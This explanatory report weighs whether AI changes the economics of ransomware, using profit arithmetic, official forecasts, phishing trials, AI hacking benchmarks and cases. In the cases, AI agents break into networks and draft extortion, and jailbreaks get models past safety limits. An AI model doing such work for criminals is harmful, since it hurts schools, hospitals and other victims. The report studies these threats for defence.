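# Will AI substantially change the economics of ransomware and cybercrime?

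## How ransomware makes money and what officials expect AI to change

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays a ransom, usually in cryptocurrency. The word also covers attacks in which gangs lock nothing and only steal data and threaten to publish it. Ransomware is a business with suppliers, contractors and running costs. Criminals can now use AI models to write code and fluent messages in most languages. They can also use AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools and decide each step themselves. People who study cybercrime disagree about how much this matters. Some think AI mainly makes existing criminal work cheaper. Others think it also gives criminals new abilities and new things to sell. Knowing who does what in a ransomware attack, and who earns what from it, helps in judging between these views.

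### Who does the work and who earns the money

A few developers write ransomware and many more criminals use it, usually through an arrangement called ransomware-as-a-service. The developers build the software, run a website for negotiations and leaks, and rent the package to affiliates, who carry out the attacks. The affiliate keeps most of any ransom, often around 80%, and the developers take the rest. When Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast, paid 75 bitcoins to the DarkSide gang in May 2021, about 85% went to the affiliate.

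Affiliates buy other services too. An access broker sells initial access, a way into the victim's network such as a working password for its remote login system. The broker charges a flat price and keeps it whether or not the victim pays. Negotiators judge what a company can afford, set deadlines and decide how far to lower the demand. Victims also hire negotiators of their own. Launderers then turn the cryptocurrency into money the gang can spend, in return for a share of it.

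These people carry very different risks. The broker gets paid up front. The developers earn only when a victim pays, but one more attack costs them almost nothing. The affiliate has to work on every attack and earns nothing when the victim refuses to pay. So if AI reduces the work an attack takes, the affiliate benefits first.

A ransomware victim with good backups can restore its locked files and refuse to pay. In late 2019 the Maze gang began to copy victims' files before locking them, and to publish the files of those who refused. Other gangs soon did the same. Backups don't protect against a leak, so a law firm that could restore every machine overnight still has a reason to pay. Stolen files also help a gang set the ransom, since they may include the victim's accounts or insurance policy. Someone has to read through the files to find these documents, which is slow when there are many,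 but language models do this kind of work well.

Attackers can still put strong pressure on victims by disrupting their operations where backups fail, because a ransom can look cheap next to large losses. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover put its direct costs from a 2025 cyber attack at about £196 million, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the yearly report of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

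### What one attack is worth

From the affiliate's side, the economics of a single attack fit on one line:

**expected profit = payment rate × ransom × share kept − labour − price of access**

The payment rate is the share of victims who pay. The affiliate bears the costs of labour and access every time. The other three terms are multiplied together, so halving any one of them halves expected income.

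Some invented round numbers illustrate an affiliate's average profit per attack. Suppose a quarter of victims pay, the affiliate keeps 80% of each ransom, and each attack costs $10,000 in labour and $1,400 for access. A $200,000 ransom then brings in $40,000 on average, leaving $28,600 after costs. A $20,000 ransom brings in $4,000, so the affiliate loses $7,400. If AI cut the labour cost to $1,000, the affiliate would instead make $1,600 on the smaller ransom.

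| Invented example | Profit on a $200,000 ransom | Profit on a $20,000 ransom | Ransom needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour $10,000, 25% pay | $28,600 | −$7,400 | $57,000 |
| Labour $1,000, 25% pay | $37,600 | $1,600 | $12,000 |
| Labour $1,000, 15% pay | $21,600 | $0 | $20,000 |

The last column shows the ransom at which an attack breaks even on average, calculated as total cost divided by (payment rate × share kept). Cheaper labour lowers it from $57,000 to $12,000, so many small firms, schools and clinics that were not worth the trouble become worth attacking.

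In attacks on large victims, a drop in willingness to pay can outweigh a large gain in efficiency. The labour saving from AI adds $9,000 to a profit of $28,600, but a fall in the payment rate from 25% to a little over 19% would cancel that gain. If the rate falls to 15%, the affiliate earns less per attack than before AI, even though it has cut its labour bill by nine-tenths.

Once labour is cheap, access makes up more than half of the cost of an attack, up from about an eighth, so brokers could raise their prices and take part of the gain unless AI makes breaking in cheaper as well. Cheaper labour also lets a crew run more attacks. With $100,000 to spend on labour, it can run ten in the first case and a hundred in the third. Ten large attacks at a profit of $28,600 each make $286,000, while a hundred at $21,600 each make $2.16 million, so total profit rises more than sevenfold even though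 profit per attack falls. This assumes the crew can find ninety more large victims whom nobody else is already attacking, and can buy access at the old price. If the extra victims are small, they add no profit at a 15% payment rate.

### What would count as a substantial change

A cheaper attack alone does not make the change substantial, because almost any useful software lowers somebody's costs. The formula suggests five things to look for.

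- **More attacks.** With less labour in each attack, the same people can carry out more of them.
- **Smaller victims.** The break-even ransom falls, and gangs go after organisations they used to ignore.
- **New entrants.** If AI replaces skill as well as time, people who could not have run an attack before will start to run them.
- **New sources of revenue.** These lie outside the formula. Examples are criminal AI services (chatbots and tools sold to other criminals as free of safety limits) and deepfake fraud, which is theft by means of AI-made voices, images or video of real people.
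- **Higher total revenue.** Criminals as a group take in more money, after any fall in the payment rate.

Cheaper labour alone could lead criminals to attack more often and target smaller victims. New entrants and new revenue would be better evidence that AI adds abilities. Total revenue is the hardest test to pass, because attacks can increase while fewer victims pay. Police operations, a serious flaw in popular software or a change in insurance rules could also affect any of the five measures, so a rise after AI arrived does not show that AI caused it.

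### What officials forecast

The NCSC, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, uses fixed probability terms in its forecasts, which makes them easier to compare than most. The terms come from a scale shared by British intelligence analysts, on which "almost certain" means about 95% or more, "highly likely" 80–90%, "likely" 55–75%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "unlikely" 25–35%, and "remote chance" 5% or less.

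In January 2024, NCSC judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. It was less sure about ransomware, saying that criminals' use of AI to gain access would "likely" contribute to the threat. NCSC was somewhat less cautious in the headline of its accompanying press release, which described the ransomware threat as "expected to rise".

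The analysts also estimated how much AI would help with each part of an attack, using a scale of minimal uplift, moderate uplift, uplift and significant uplift. They put organised crime groups in the same class as mid-level state hackers.

| Part of an attack | Organised crime groups | Novice criminals |
|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceptive messages and password theft | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
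| Malware and exploits | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through the network once inside | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing and sorting data | Uplift | Uplift |

In terms of the formula, AI helps attackers mostly at the start and end of an attack. Better deception lowers the cost of access, and faster sorting of stolen data could raise the ransom or the payment rate, since NCSC expected attackers to use AI to identify high-value material. AI hardly changes the skilled work an affiliate does once inside a network. Novices would therefore break into more networks but have little idea what to do next, which is a reason to expect break-ins to rise more than successful ransomware attacks.

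By May 2025 the emphasis had shifted from deception to software flaws. The NCSC judged in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that the most significant development was "highly likely" to be AI that helps people find flaws and write exploits for them. The time between a flaw being disclosed and criminals first using it had already shrunk to days, and AI would "almost certainly" shorten it further. The NCSC saw only a "remote chance" that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027, so a large share of systems would fall behind. Small organisations with no security staff seem the most likely to fall behind, and they are also the victims that attackers can afford to target when labour is cheap.

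The agency was more cautious about automation. It called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027 and wrote that skilled people "will need to remain in the loop". On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of between a quarter and a third, well above what the word suggests in ordinary speech. The same analysts warned that technical surprise was "likely".

In 2024 NCSC thought it "almost certain" that capable groups would sell AI-enabled tools to anyone willing to pay. In 2025 NCSC thought it "highly likely" that skilled criminals would try to get around the safeguards of commercial models to offer such tools "as a service", which would help novices, who start from a low base. Both forecasts apply the ransomware-as-a-service arrangement to a new product, and they bear directly on the tests of new entrants and new revenue.

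Europol, the European Union's police agency, made broader and more dramatic claims in its organised-crime threat assessment of March 2025. It said that AI speeds up crime of nearly every kind, and that fully autonomous AI could one day allow criminal networks run entirely by AI. Europol gave no date or probability for that scenario, so it deserves less weight than a forecast that could be proved wrong. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was more guarded. It found strong evidence that criminals and state hackers were using AI, but said it was uncertain whether AI had made attacks more numerous or more severe overall. It also said that no fully autonomous attack from start to finish was known.

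All three bodies expected AI to strengthen methods that criminals already used, and none had seen it replace the people who direct an attack. Their forecasts cover the five tests unevenly. Officials are confident that attacks will increase and fairly confident that AI will help novices, but neither NCSC assessment forecasts what gangs will earn or whether victims will keep paying. The omission is understandable, because an agency that defends networks is concerned with harm, and a failed extortion attempt can still shut a hospital. However, the number of attacks could rise while gangs' total income falls.

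### From forecast to observation

The best-known official prediction is from 3 November 2026, when the NCSC judged it "highly likely" in its annual review that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, as reported by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Earlier that year, the agency had judged it "likely" that attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The two predictions concern different events, so the stronger wording is not simply an upward revision. A single attack would fulfil the ransomware prediction, but exploitation at scale is much harder to achieve and would matter far more to the economics.

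In a speech previewed by The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, predicted an unprecedented rise in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find and exploit old weaknesses on a far larger scale. The summary of NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, similarly calls AI "unlikely" to change what hostile actors want and "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The year's cases support this. The agency received 1,831 reports of attacks in the twelve months to August 2026 and rated 80 nationally significant, and Constantin reported that most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, stolen passwords and deception. The NCSC also has an interest in this message, since its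 job is to get organisations to fix basic weaknesses, and some might give up if told that AI has changed everything.

Until the autumn there was little sign of the rise in attacks that officials had forecast. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks by 22 September, when Martin (2026) published *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued at the time that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. Six weeks later the annual review was more hopeful. It expected the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, who own the systems and can change them, but added that this was "not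 a given". Both positions can be true if Chismon was describing the present and the review was describing a future that depends on investment.

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were using agent software that security testers had built for legitimate work, together with cheap open models or access to commercial models from illegal resellers. Their costs had fallen, but they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. This closely matches the case where the labour term in the formula shrinks and the other terms stay the same. However, the size of the rise is not quantified, and it covers AI-assisted attacks in general, with no separate figure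 for ransomware.

The NCSC changed its language again a week later. Its blog post of 1 December, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, by Peter Haigh, opens by warning that the progress of leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The post responded to a test in which, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise that the AI Security Institute, the UK government's evaluator of AI models, had ever built, and the exercise contained no planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and urged organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours.

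In November the agency described what criminals were doing with cheap models, and in December it described what two models could do on a test network. Those capabilities help a gang only if it can get equally strong models. In 2024 NCSC had said there was a "realistic possibility" that expertise and money would become less of a barrier as better models spread. It had also assumed no major breakthrough in AI before 2026, and asked readers to keep that assumption under review.

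## The view that AI makes existing crime cheaper but does not remake it

In *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that AI speeds up parts of the work of ransomware but leaves the business much as it was. A stronger AI model changes a ransomware business only if the people running it have a reason to use it, and Lyne and MacColl argue that most of them have no such reason.

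### What made ransomware grow

Lyne and MacColl start from the premise that criminals want money and have little interest in novelty for its own sake. So many organisations are badly defended that the supply of possible victims is practically unlimited. A gang whose phishing emails still work will keep sending them. Developing a new method takes time and may fail, so gangs mostly do it when an old one stops paying. The Maze gang's move to publishing stolen files fits this pattern, since victims with good backups had been able to refuse to pay.

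People who hold this view rely mainly on the history of ransomware. When ransomware took off in the late 2010s, the software had much in common with banking malware that had been around for nearly a decade, but the business had changed. Gangs began to target organisations instead of individuals, because organisations could pay more. They ran attacks by hand and set each ransom to suit the victim. Specialists began to sell services to one another, and gangs built up brands so that victims would trust them to keep a bargain. Cryptocurrency gave them all a cheap and reliable way to collect payment.

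Cryptocurrency fits awkwardly on that list because it is a technology. Criminals didn't invent it, and it made large ransoms practical to collect whether or not their older schemes were failing. The history therefore doesn't show that technology is unimportant.

In the past, new technology has changed the business of cybercrime when it removed whatever was limiting criminals' income, and better malware has rarely done that.

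### Whether gangs are short of victims

Lyne and MacColl think that access to victims' systems isn't what limits criminals' income today. Their example is the Cl0p gang, which used a single flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to take data relating to more than a thousand victims. They report "indications" that the gang then struggled to manage so many, though they give no source. If a gang can't handle the victims it has, a model that finds more software flaws will add little to its income.

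The arithmetic of a single attack supports the same conclusion. In the invented example with $10,000 of labour, free access would lower the break-even ransom only from $57,000 to $50,000, a much smaller drop than cheaper labour produced.

However, the Cl0p case also gives a reason to expect a larger effect from AI. If a gang holds files from 1,000 victims but has only enough people to negotiate with 100, software that could read the files and draft messages for the other 900 might greatly raise the gang's income without any new break-ins.

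Lyne and MacColl partly concede this. Gangs often copy entire databases and then lack the staff, the knowledge and sometimes the English to find what is valuable in them. A gang called FulcrumSec has used a language model to search stolen data for leverage and used the results in its negotiation with the victim. If such searches raise ransoms or payment rates, they write, searching stolen data could become a specialist service that gangs buy. They also see a possible market in reselling old stolen data.

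This is a large concession, because a gang could keep its business model and still earn far more. In the same invented example, with a $200,000 ransom, raising the payment rate from 25% to 35% would add $16,000 to the profit on each attack, nearly twice the gain from cutting labour by nine-tenths. So far, though, the evidence is that one gang tried the method, and nobody has shown that it makes victims pay.

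Most of the uses Lyne and MacColl describe are more mundane. In leaked chats, members of the Black Basta gang discussed using ChatGPT for phishing, debugging their tools and checking stolen email addresses. Even in the JADEPUFFER case, where an AI agent carried out much of the attack, a person chose the target and built the infrastructure. Lyne and MacColl expect agents to spread widely only if existing methods become much less profitable, so a steep fall in the payment rate could lead to the change they doubt will happen.

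### What criminals do with AI

If this view is right, criminals should talk about AI a great deal but change their work only a little. Researchers from the universities of Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde looked for this pattern on underground forums, in a study summarised in the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* (2026). They searched a collection of more than 100 million posts for AI-related terms and found 97,895 matching discussion threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. They grouped the threads by topic with software and read about 3,200 of them closely. A language model classed fewer than 3% of the 97,895 threads as being about coding or hacking with AI, so the total overstates the amount of relevant discussion.

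Forum users benefited most from AI in schemes that already depended on volume and earned little per item. They used it to fill websites with text that would collect advertising money, write e-books, run social media bots and keep up conversations in romance scams. Skilled programmers saved time on routine code, much of it for legal jobs or hobbies. The researchers saw almost no discussion of using AI to scale up ransomware.

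Novices gained little from AI's ability to write code because they could already get ready-made attack scripts cheaply or for free. A beginner who asks a chatbot for something better has to know what to ask for and notice when the answer is wrong. One user warned that without basic programming knowledge you can't tell which part of the code broke. Many beginners had also come to the forums for company and a sense of belonging, which they didn't want from a chatbot.

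Many forum posts asked for free access to criminal AI services such as WormGPT and FraudGPT, or speculated about what they would do to hacking. But the researchers found no significant evidence that anyone had used these services successfully, and users complained that the code didn't work without expert help. The apparent developers of one much-publicised service left the market and admitted that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety limits. Users then turned to jailbreaking mainstream models, but from late 2024 they grew frustrated with that too, because a working jailbreak often lasted a week or less.

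The latest version of the study adds data up to July 2026 and changes one part of its conclusion. From January, coding with AI spread through the forums much as it did through the legal software industry, but it worked well only for people who were already skilled. Newcomers complained that they couldn't get anything useful. Others announced a finished program but then couldn't make money from it. Many users reported falling prices for software work, as one would expect when everybody gets the same tool at once, because competition passes much of the saving on to customers.

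These forums are open to anyone, so they reveal little about closed gangs, and a criminal with a profitable method has good reason to keep it secret. The researchers reply that a real breakthrough would have led to guides and services for sale, as earlier ones did. That argument is convincing for novices, who are most likely to use open forums, but weaker for an established ransomware crew with its own developers. The data also end before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported, which began in September 2026.

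The NCSC's 2024 forecast that novices would gain more than organised groups could still hold for phishing, on which the forums offer little evidence.

If AI rewards people who already have skills, it could also leave fewer groups in control of the criminal market. A ransomware attack that depends on several suppliers is only as reliable as the worst of them, so a group has a reason to do more of the work itself. Language models make that easier by replacing some of the specialists, such as the people who answer victims' questions. A few large groups might then sell complete packages to smaller gangs. This argument is theoretical, and recent history doesn't support it so far. Lyne and MacColl note that many groups have fragmented in the past couple of years. Cheap general-purpose models also make concentration less likely, because a small crew can rent the same model as a large one.

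### What the AI companies can see

AI companies have different evidence about the same people, because they can read what users type. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) described fraud networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT to write scripts, translate messages and keep victims talking. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025), the company's wider report that month found that attackers were adding AI to their existing tools. Russian-language groups, for example, were trying to refine parts of their malware. OpenAI's February 2026 update, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), again describes people combining AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts.

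Google's Threat Intelligence Group similarly reported in January 2025 that attackers using Gemini worked faster but had not developed novel capabilities. By November, it had described malware that queries a language model while running, some of it still experimental, so the earlier finding no longer fully holds.

Each company sees only its own users. OpenAI notes that one operation may use different AI models at different stages, in which case no single provider sees all of it. None of the companies can see a criminal who runs an open model on a private computer. The reports are good evidence of what some criminals do with AI, but they can't show how common it is or how much money it makes.

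### What a convincing email costs

The best measurements of saved labour come from experiments on spear phishing, deceptive messages written for one particular person. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, tested emails on 101 volunteers, mostly recruited around universities. They had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but didn't know that the researchers would track their clicks. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. One group got an ordinary phishing email and another got an email written by human experts. For the other two, an AI tool searched the web for each person and wrote a personal message. In one of these two groups, a human could correct the message. The tool used two 2024 models, GPT-4o for the research and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the writing.

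| Email | Clicked the link | Labour counted per email | Estimated profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 12% | 15 minutes | −$0.80 |
| Human experts | 54% | 30 minutes | $1.20 |
| AI alone | 54% | 1 minute | $98.00 |
| AI with human corrections | 56% | about 4 minutes | $39.70 |

The AI tool cost about four cents per email. The researchers did the same work by hand for four people, which took 34 minutes per person.

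The click rates are uncertain because each group had only about 25 people. A formatting error affected 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who got those clicked, compared with about 38% of the other 13. The overall rate may therefore overstate how well the experts did. However, the experts sent everyone in their group the same message, so the trial didn't compare AI with humans who tailored each email.

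The profit column also assumes that the criminal's time is worth the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, that 2.35% of clicks lead to a theft, and that each theft brings in $136. An hour of AI phishing at one email a minute then brings in about $103, before subtracting $3 for computing and web domains and $2.25 for time. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can raise profits up to fifty-fold in large campaigns. However, they count 15 minutes of labour for every ordinary phishing email, when spammers write one text and send it to thousands of people. This makes ordinary phishing look much less profitable than it is.

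*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) found lower click rates in a later and far larger trial, which emailed 7,741 staff at a German university. AI-personalised emails got clicks from 10.0% of recipients, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by AI and 4.1% for one written by a human. When a researcher spent seven minutes personalising each email, 24.2% of recipients clicked, though there were only 100 of them. The AI-personalised emails cost about three cents each.

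This was not an exact replication. Czybik and colleagues used small open models on their own hardware, and the university had warned staff to expect a phishing exercise. Both probably lowered the click rate. The emails also bypassed the spam filter, which could have raised the rate, but the filter caught only one of 3,949 messages when the team tested it separately.

The apparent near-tripling of clicks is partly due to who received which email. Only people with information about them online could get a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. The team also sent generic emails to about 600 people who had such information. Averaged across the subgroups, about 7% of them clicked on the AI-written version and 5% on the human-written one. Compared with those rates, personalising the email raised clicks by a factor of one and a half to two.

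How much an attacker saves by using AI depends on wages. Each click cost the AI attacker about 30 cents. The human needed 29 minutes of work per click, worth about $17 at the average US wage but $1.10 at the global average. A criminal who can already hire people at low wages therefore saves much less than the comparison with an American expert suggests.

Better models may close the gap with human writers. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reported click rates of up to 44% for emails written by GPT-4 and up to 79% for human-designed ones. In the 2024 trial, the two were level. Results also vary a lot with the audience. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), 12 of 108 older people fell for at least one of 268 AI-written emails.

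### Why clicks are not income

In the two university trials, a click led to a survey or a training page, so nobody lost money. In a real attack, the victim still has to enter a password or open a file after clicking, and the criminal has to get past any further login checks and find something to steal. Heiding and colleagues had no good data on how often this works, so they used rates from legal online marketing, where 0.6% to 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and say their profit estimates are probably too high as a result.

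The estimates are very sensitive to the click and conversion rates. With the German trial's 10% click rate and all else equal, the profit falls from $98 an hour to about $14. At the lowest conversion rate, it becomes a small loss. Heiding and colleagues put the cost of building the AI tool at $16,120, which an attacker would recover after about 9,900 emails on their middle assumptions, or about 69,000 at the 10% click rate.

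For a ransomware gang, a click is at best the start of initial access. Even crude emails can get enough clicks at a large organisation. The generic message written by a human in the German trial got 79, and an attacker may need only one. Personalised emails matter more against small targets. In a firm with ten employees who each decide independently, a 4% click rate gives the attacker about a one-in-three chance of at least one click, and a 10% rate gives about two in three. The affiliate must then still take over the network and negotiate a ransom, which is a lot of work for the small amount such a firm can pay.

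## The view that AI opens new capabilities and new markets

People who expect AI to change cybercrime more deeply focus on the work needed to attack a small victim. If a model can do that work for a few dollars, victims and methods that were never profitable before become profitable. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument and tests parts of it.

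### When attention to each victim is cheap

Carlini and colleagues start from a choice that attackers have always faced. A criminal can study one rich target closely, or hit thousands of people in the same way, but human attention costs too much to do both. They write the value of an attack as a simple formula:

**value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding a flaw and building the exploit**

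An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. Developing one takes a lot of work whether the program has ten thousand users or ten million, so attackers concentrate on popular software, where they can spread the cost over many victims. Carlini and colleagues estimate that even with an up-front cost of only $1,000, an attacker needs several thousand potential victims to expect any profit. Little-used programs are usually easier to break into, but few attackers target them.

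AI could change two terms in this formula. It could lower the cost of finding a flaw in an obscure program, and it could raise the profit per victim by reading each victim's files. Ransomware gangs lock everyone's files because almost everyone wants them back, but some victims would pay more to keep a particular email private.

This is also cheaper labour in a sense, but nobody was doing this work at the old price. Spammers sent phishing emails long before AI, whereas no gang read every message on every computer it infected. If AI makes that reading cheap enough to be profitable, criminals gain a new source of income, and the marginal victim (the one whose expected ransom only just covers the cost of the attack) could be a private individual.

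Carlini and colleagues think criminals can tolerate models' mistakes, since an attacker who fails one time in ten loses only a tenth of the income. This reasoning holds when failures go unnoticed, but inside a company's network, a failed attempt can alert the defenders and cost the attacker the whole ransom.

### What the demonstrations cost

The main test used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional scanning tool found just over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of its hits were genuine. A language model found over 600, with more than 95% genuine. The scan cost $1.50 and the model cost $60 to $100. A stronger model, prompted to describe everyone each employee wrote to, identified an employee who was having an affair with a colleague. Running this model on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or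 tens of dollars per employee.

The researchers tested the idea about little-used software by giving a model the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. The model flagged 54 possible flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious. Running it cost $270. The extensions with serious flaws had fewer than 3,000 users between them, so an attacker would have to earn more than nine cents from every user to pay for the model. The researchers also had to check all 54 reports by hand. At half an hour each and $50 an hour, that would cost $1,350, five times as much as the model.

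A search through a million random web images did worse. It cost about a cent per image and found 12 with real financial information, or more than $800 for each one found. Carlini and colleagues say that several of their attacks were too expensive to be worthwhile in 2025. Their argument depends on prices falling, and prices had already fallen a long way. A small model beat the original GPT-4 at finding passwords, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price.

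Their assumption that models could not yet find new flaws in popular, well-tested software is already out of date. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, including some in widely used software and mobile systems, although it still failed most of the medium and hard challenges. Criminals with a model this good would have less need to target obscure programs. But the makers of popular software can use the same models and issue fixes. When Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws in the browser extensions, one developer fixed the problem and none of the others replied. Attackers may therefore keep their advantage longest in software that nobody maintains.

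### The price of an AI break-in

Attempts to estimate the cost of AI hacking go back to early 2024. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (2024), GPT-4 succeeded in 43% of its attempts on a set of test websites, at an average of $9.81 per success. The researchers guessed that a security analyst would cost about $80. They then tried the model on about 50 real websites that looked old and neglected, and it found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information.

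Two months later, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested GPT-4 on 15 flaws that were already public. It exploited 87% of them within five tries when given a description of each flaw, but only 7% without one. Each success cost $8.80, compared with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time. That saving depends on the expert's wage and would disappear at $17.60 an hour.

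The AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured attacks on whole simulated networks. One imitates a weakly defended company with about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take it over. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of one long attempt at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An attempt cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open models that anyone can download and run. But GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse.

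By December, GPT-6.2 Astra could take over the much harder network that prompted the NCSC's warning that month. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The testers had switched off GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

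| Test | Cost of the AI model | Estimate for a human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Hack a test website (February 2024) | $9.81 per success | $80 |
| Exploit one published flaw (April 2024) | $8.80 per success | $25 |
| Attack a weakly defended test network (mid-2026) | $1.19 to $85 per attempt | about 20 hours |
| Take over a better-defended test network (December 2026) | $50 for the fastest run | no figure |

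The cost of hacking with AI has stayed below $100 even as the target has grown from one flaw to an entire network. In the hypothetical ransomware attack, labour cost $10,000, so at $50 the hacking itself would be almost free. Most of the remaining cost would be paying people. When AISI tested one of its own systems, a model found a real way in for under £150, but the institute still needed its most experienced engineers to pick out the important reports.

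Criminals also need a model that will do the work. OpenAI can block users who try to break into networks, but nobody can withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it. AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, criminals will be able to download an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. AISI warns that its measurement doesn't predict whether open models will match the largest recent jumps in capability.

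### Who did what in the known cases

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* soon identified it as a research prototype from New York University's engineering school. Infosecurity Magazine explained that the team had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site that checks files for malware, where ESET found it without knowing its origin. ESET (2025) updated its announcement to describe PromptLock as a proof of concept, but kept the word "first".

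*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which a model examined an infected machine, picked out sensitive files, decided whether to steal, lock or destroy them, and wrote the ransom note. One run cost about $0.70. The paper argues that this makes small victims profitable, but its experiment started with the attacker already on the machine and left out spreading through the network, evading security software, negotiation and payment. Affiliates can already rent finished ransomware for a share of the proceeds, so the $0.70 run mostly replaces work that cost them little per attack. The smaller of the two models tested also wrote the encryption correctly in only one of eight cases, and victims will soon stop paying a gang that can't restore their files.

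The same month, Anthropic reported that a real criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent looked for vulnerable systems, helped to break in, chose which files to take, studied the victims' finances to suggest a ransom, and drafted the threats. The human chose the goals and directed the work. Some demands exceeded $500,000, but Anthropic didn't say what, if anything, the victims paid.

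This attacker didn't lock any files, and so didn't need to rent ransomware. An affiliate who keeps the whole ransom instead of 80% earns 25% more from each payment. AI could therefore reduce ransomware developers' income as well as affiliates' labour.

The same report described someone who used Claude to build several kinds of ransomware, then sold them to other criminals for $400 to $1,200 each. Anthropic thought this person couldn't have made them work without AI. This is good evidence that AI brought in a new seller, although the product was not new. The income was probably modest, since even at $1,200 each the seller would need 34 sales to match the $40,000 that the affiliate in the invented example collects on average from one large attack.

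JADEPUFFER, which the security company Sysdig described in 2026, was more automated, since the person involved mainly prepared the attack. In 2024 the NCSC had expected AI to give organised criminals minimal help once they were inside a network, but this case suggests that the forecast no longer holds.

So does an attack on schools that Bitdefender, another security company, described in November 2026. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware gang broke into one school in the UK and used it to reach others. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu inferred from the timing that a person was probably choosing each step while a model corrected the errors. When a command failed, a new version followed within 40 to 101 seconds, however much of it had changed, but between tasks the attacker paused for minutes. The commands also had typical signs of a model's writing, such as numbered revisions of the same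 script and settings that contradicted the backup software's manual. Bitdefender never saw the model, and Baciu allows that a person may have been copying text to and from it.

The tools in the 3AM attack were all familiar. The model seems to have done tedious, fiddly work that a crew would otherwise need a competent technician to do. Cheap labour should make poorly funded victims such as schools profitable to attack, but gangs were attacking schools long before they had AI. Neither JADEPUFFER nor the 3AM case shows that the attacker earned more than a human crew would have.

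### Selling stolen data

FulcrumSec, the gang that used a language model to search stolen files for leverage, is the closest real example of what Carlini and colleagues described. Using the invented numbers, with a $200,000 ransom, each percentage point added to the payment rate earns the affiliate an average of $1,600 per victim. A search that costs $3,000 per victim therefore pays for itself if it persuades two more victims in a hundred to pay. With a $20,000 ransom, it would have to persuade 19 more in a hundred. At 2025 prices, a thorough search made sense mainly against large victims, but it becomes worthwhile against smaller ones as prices fall.

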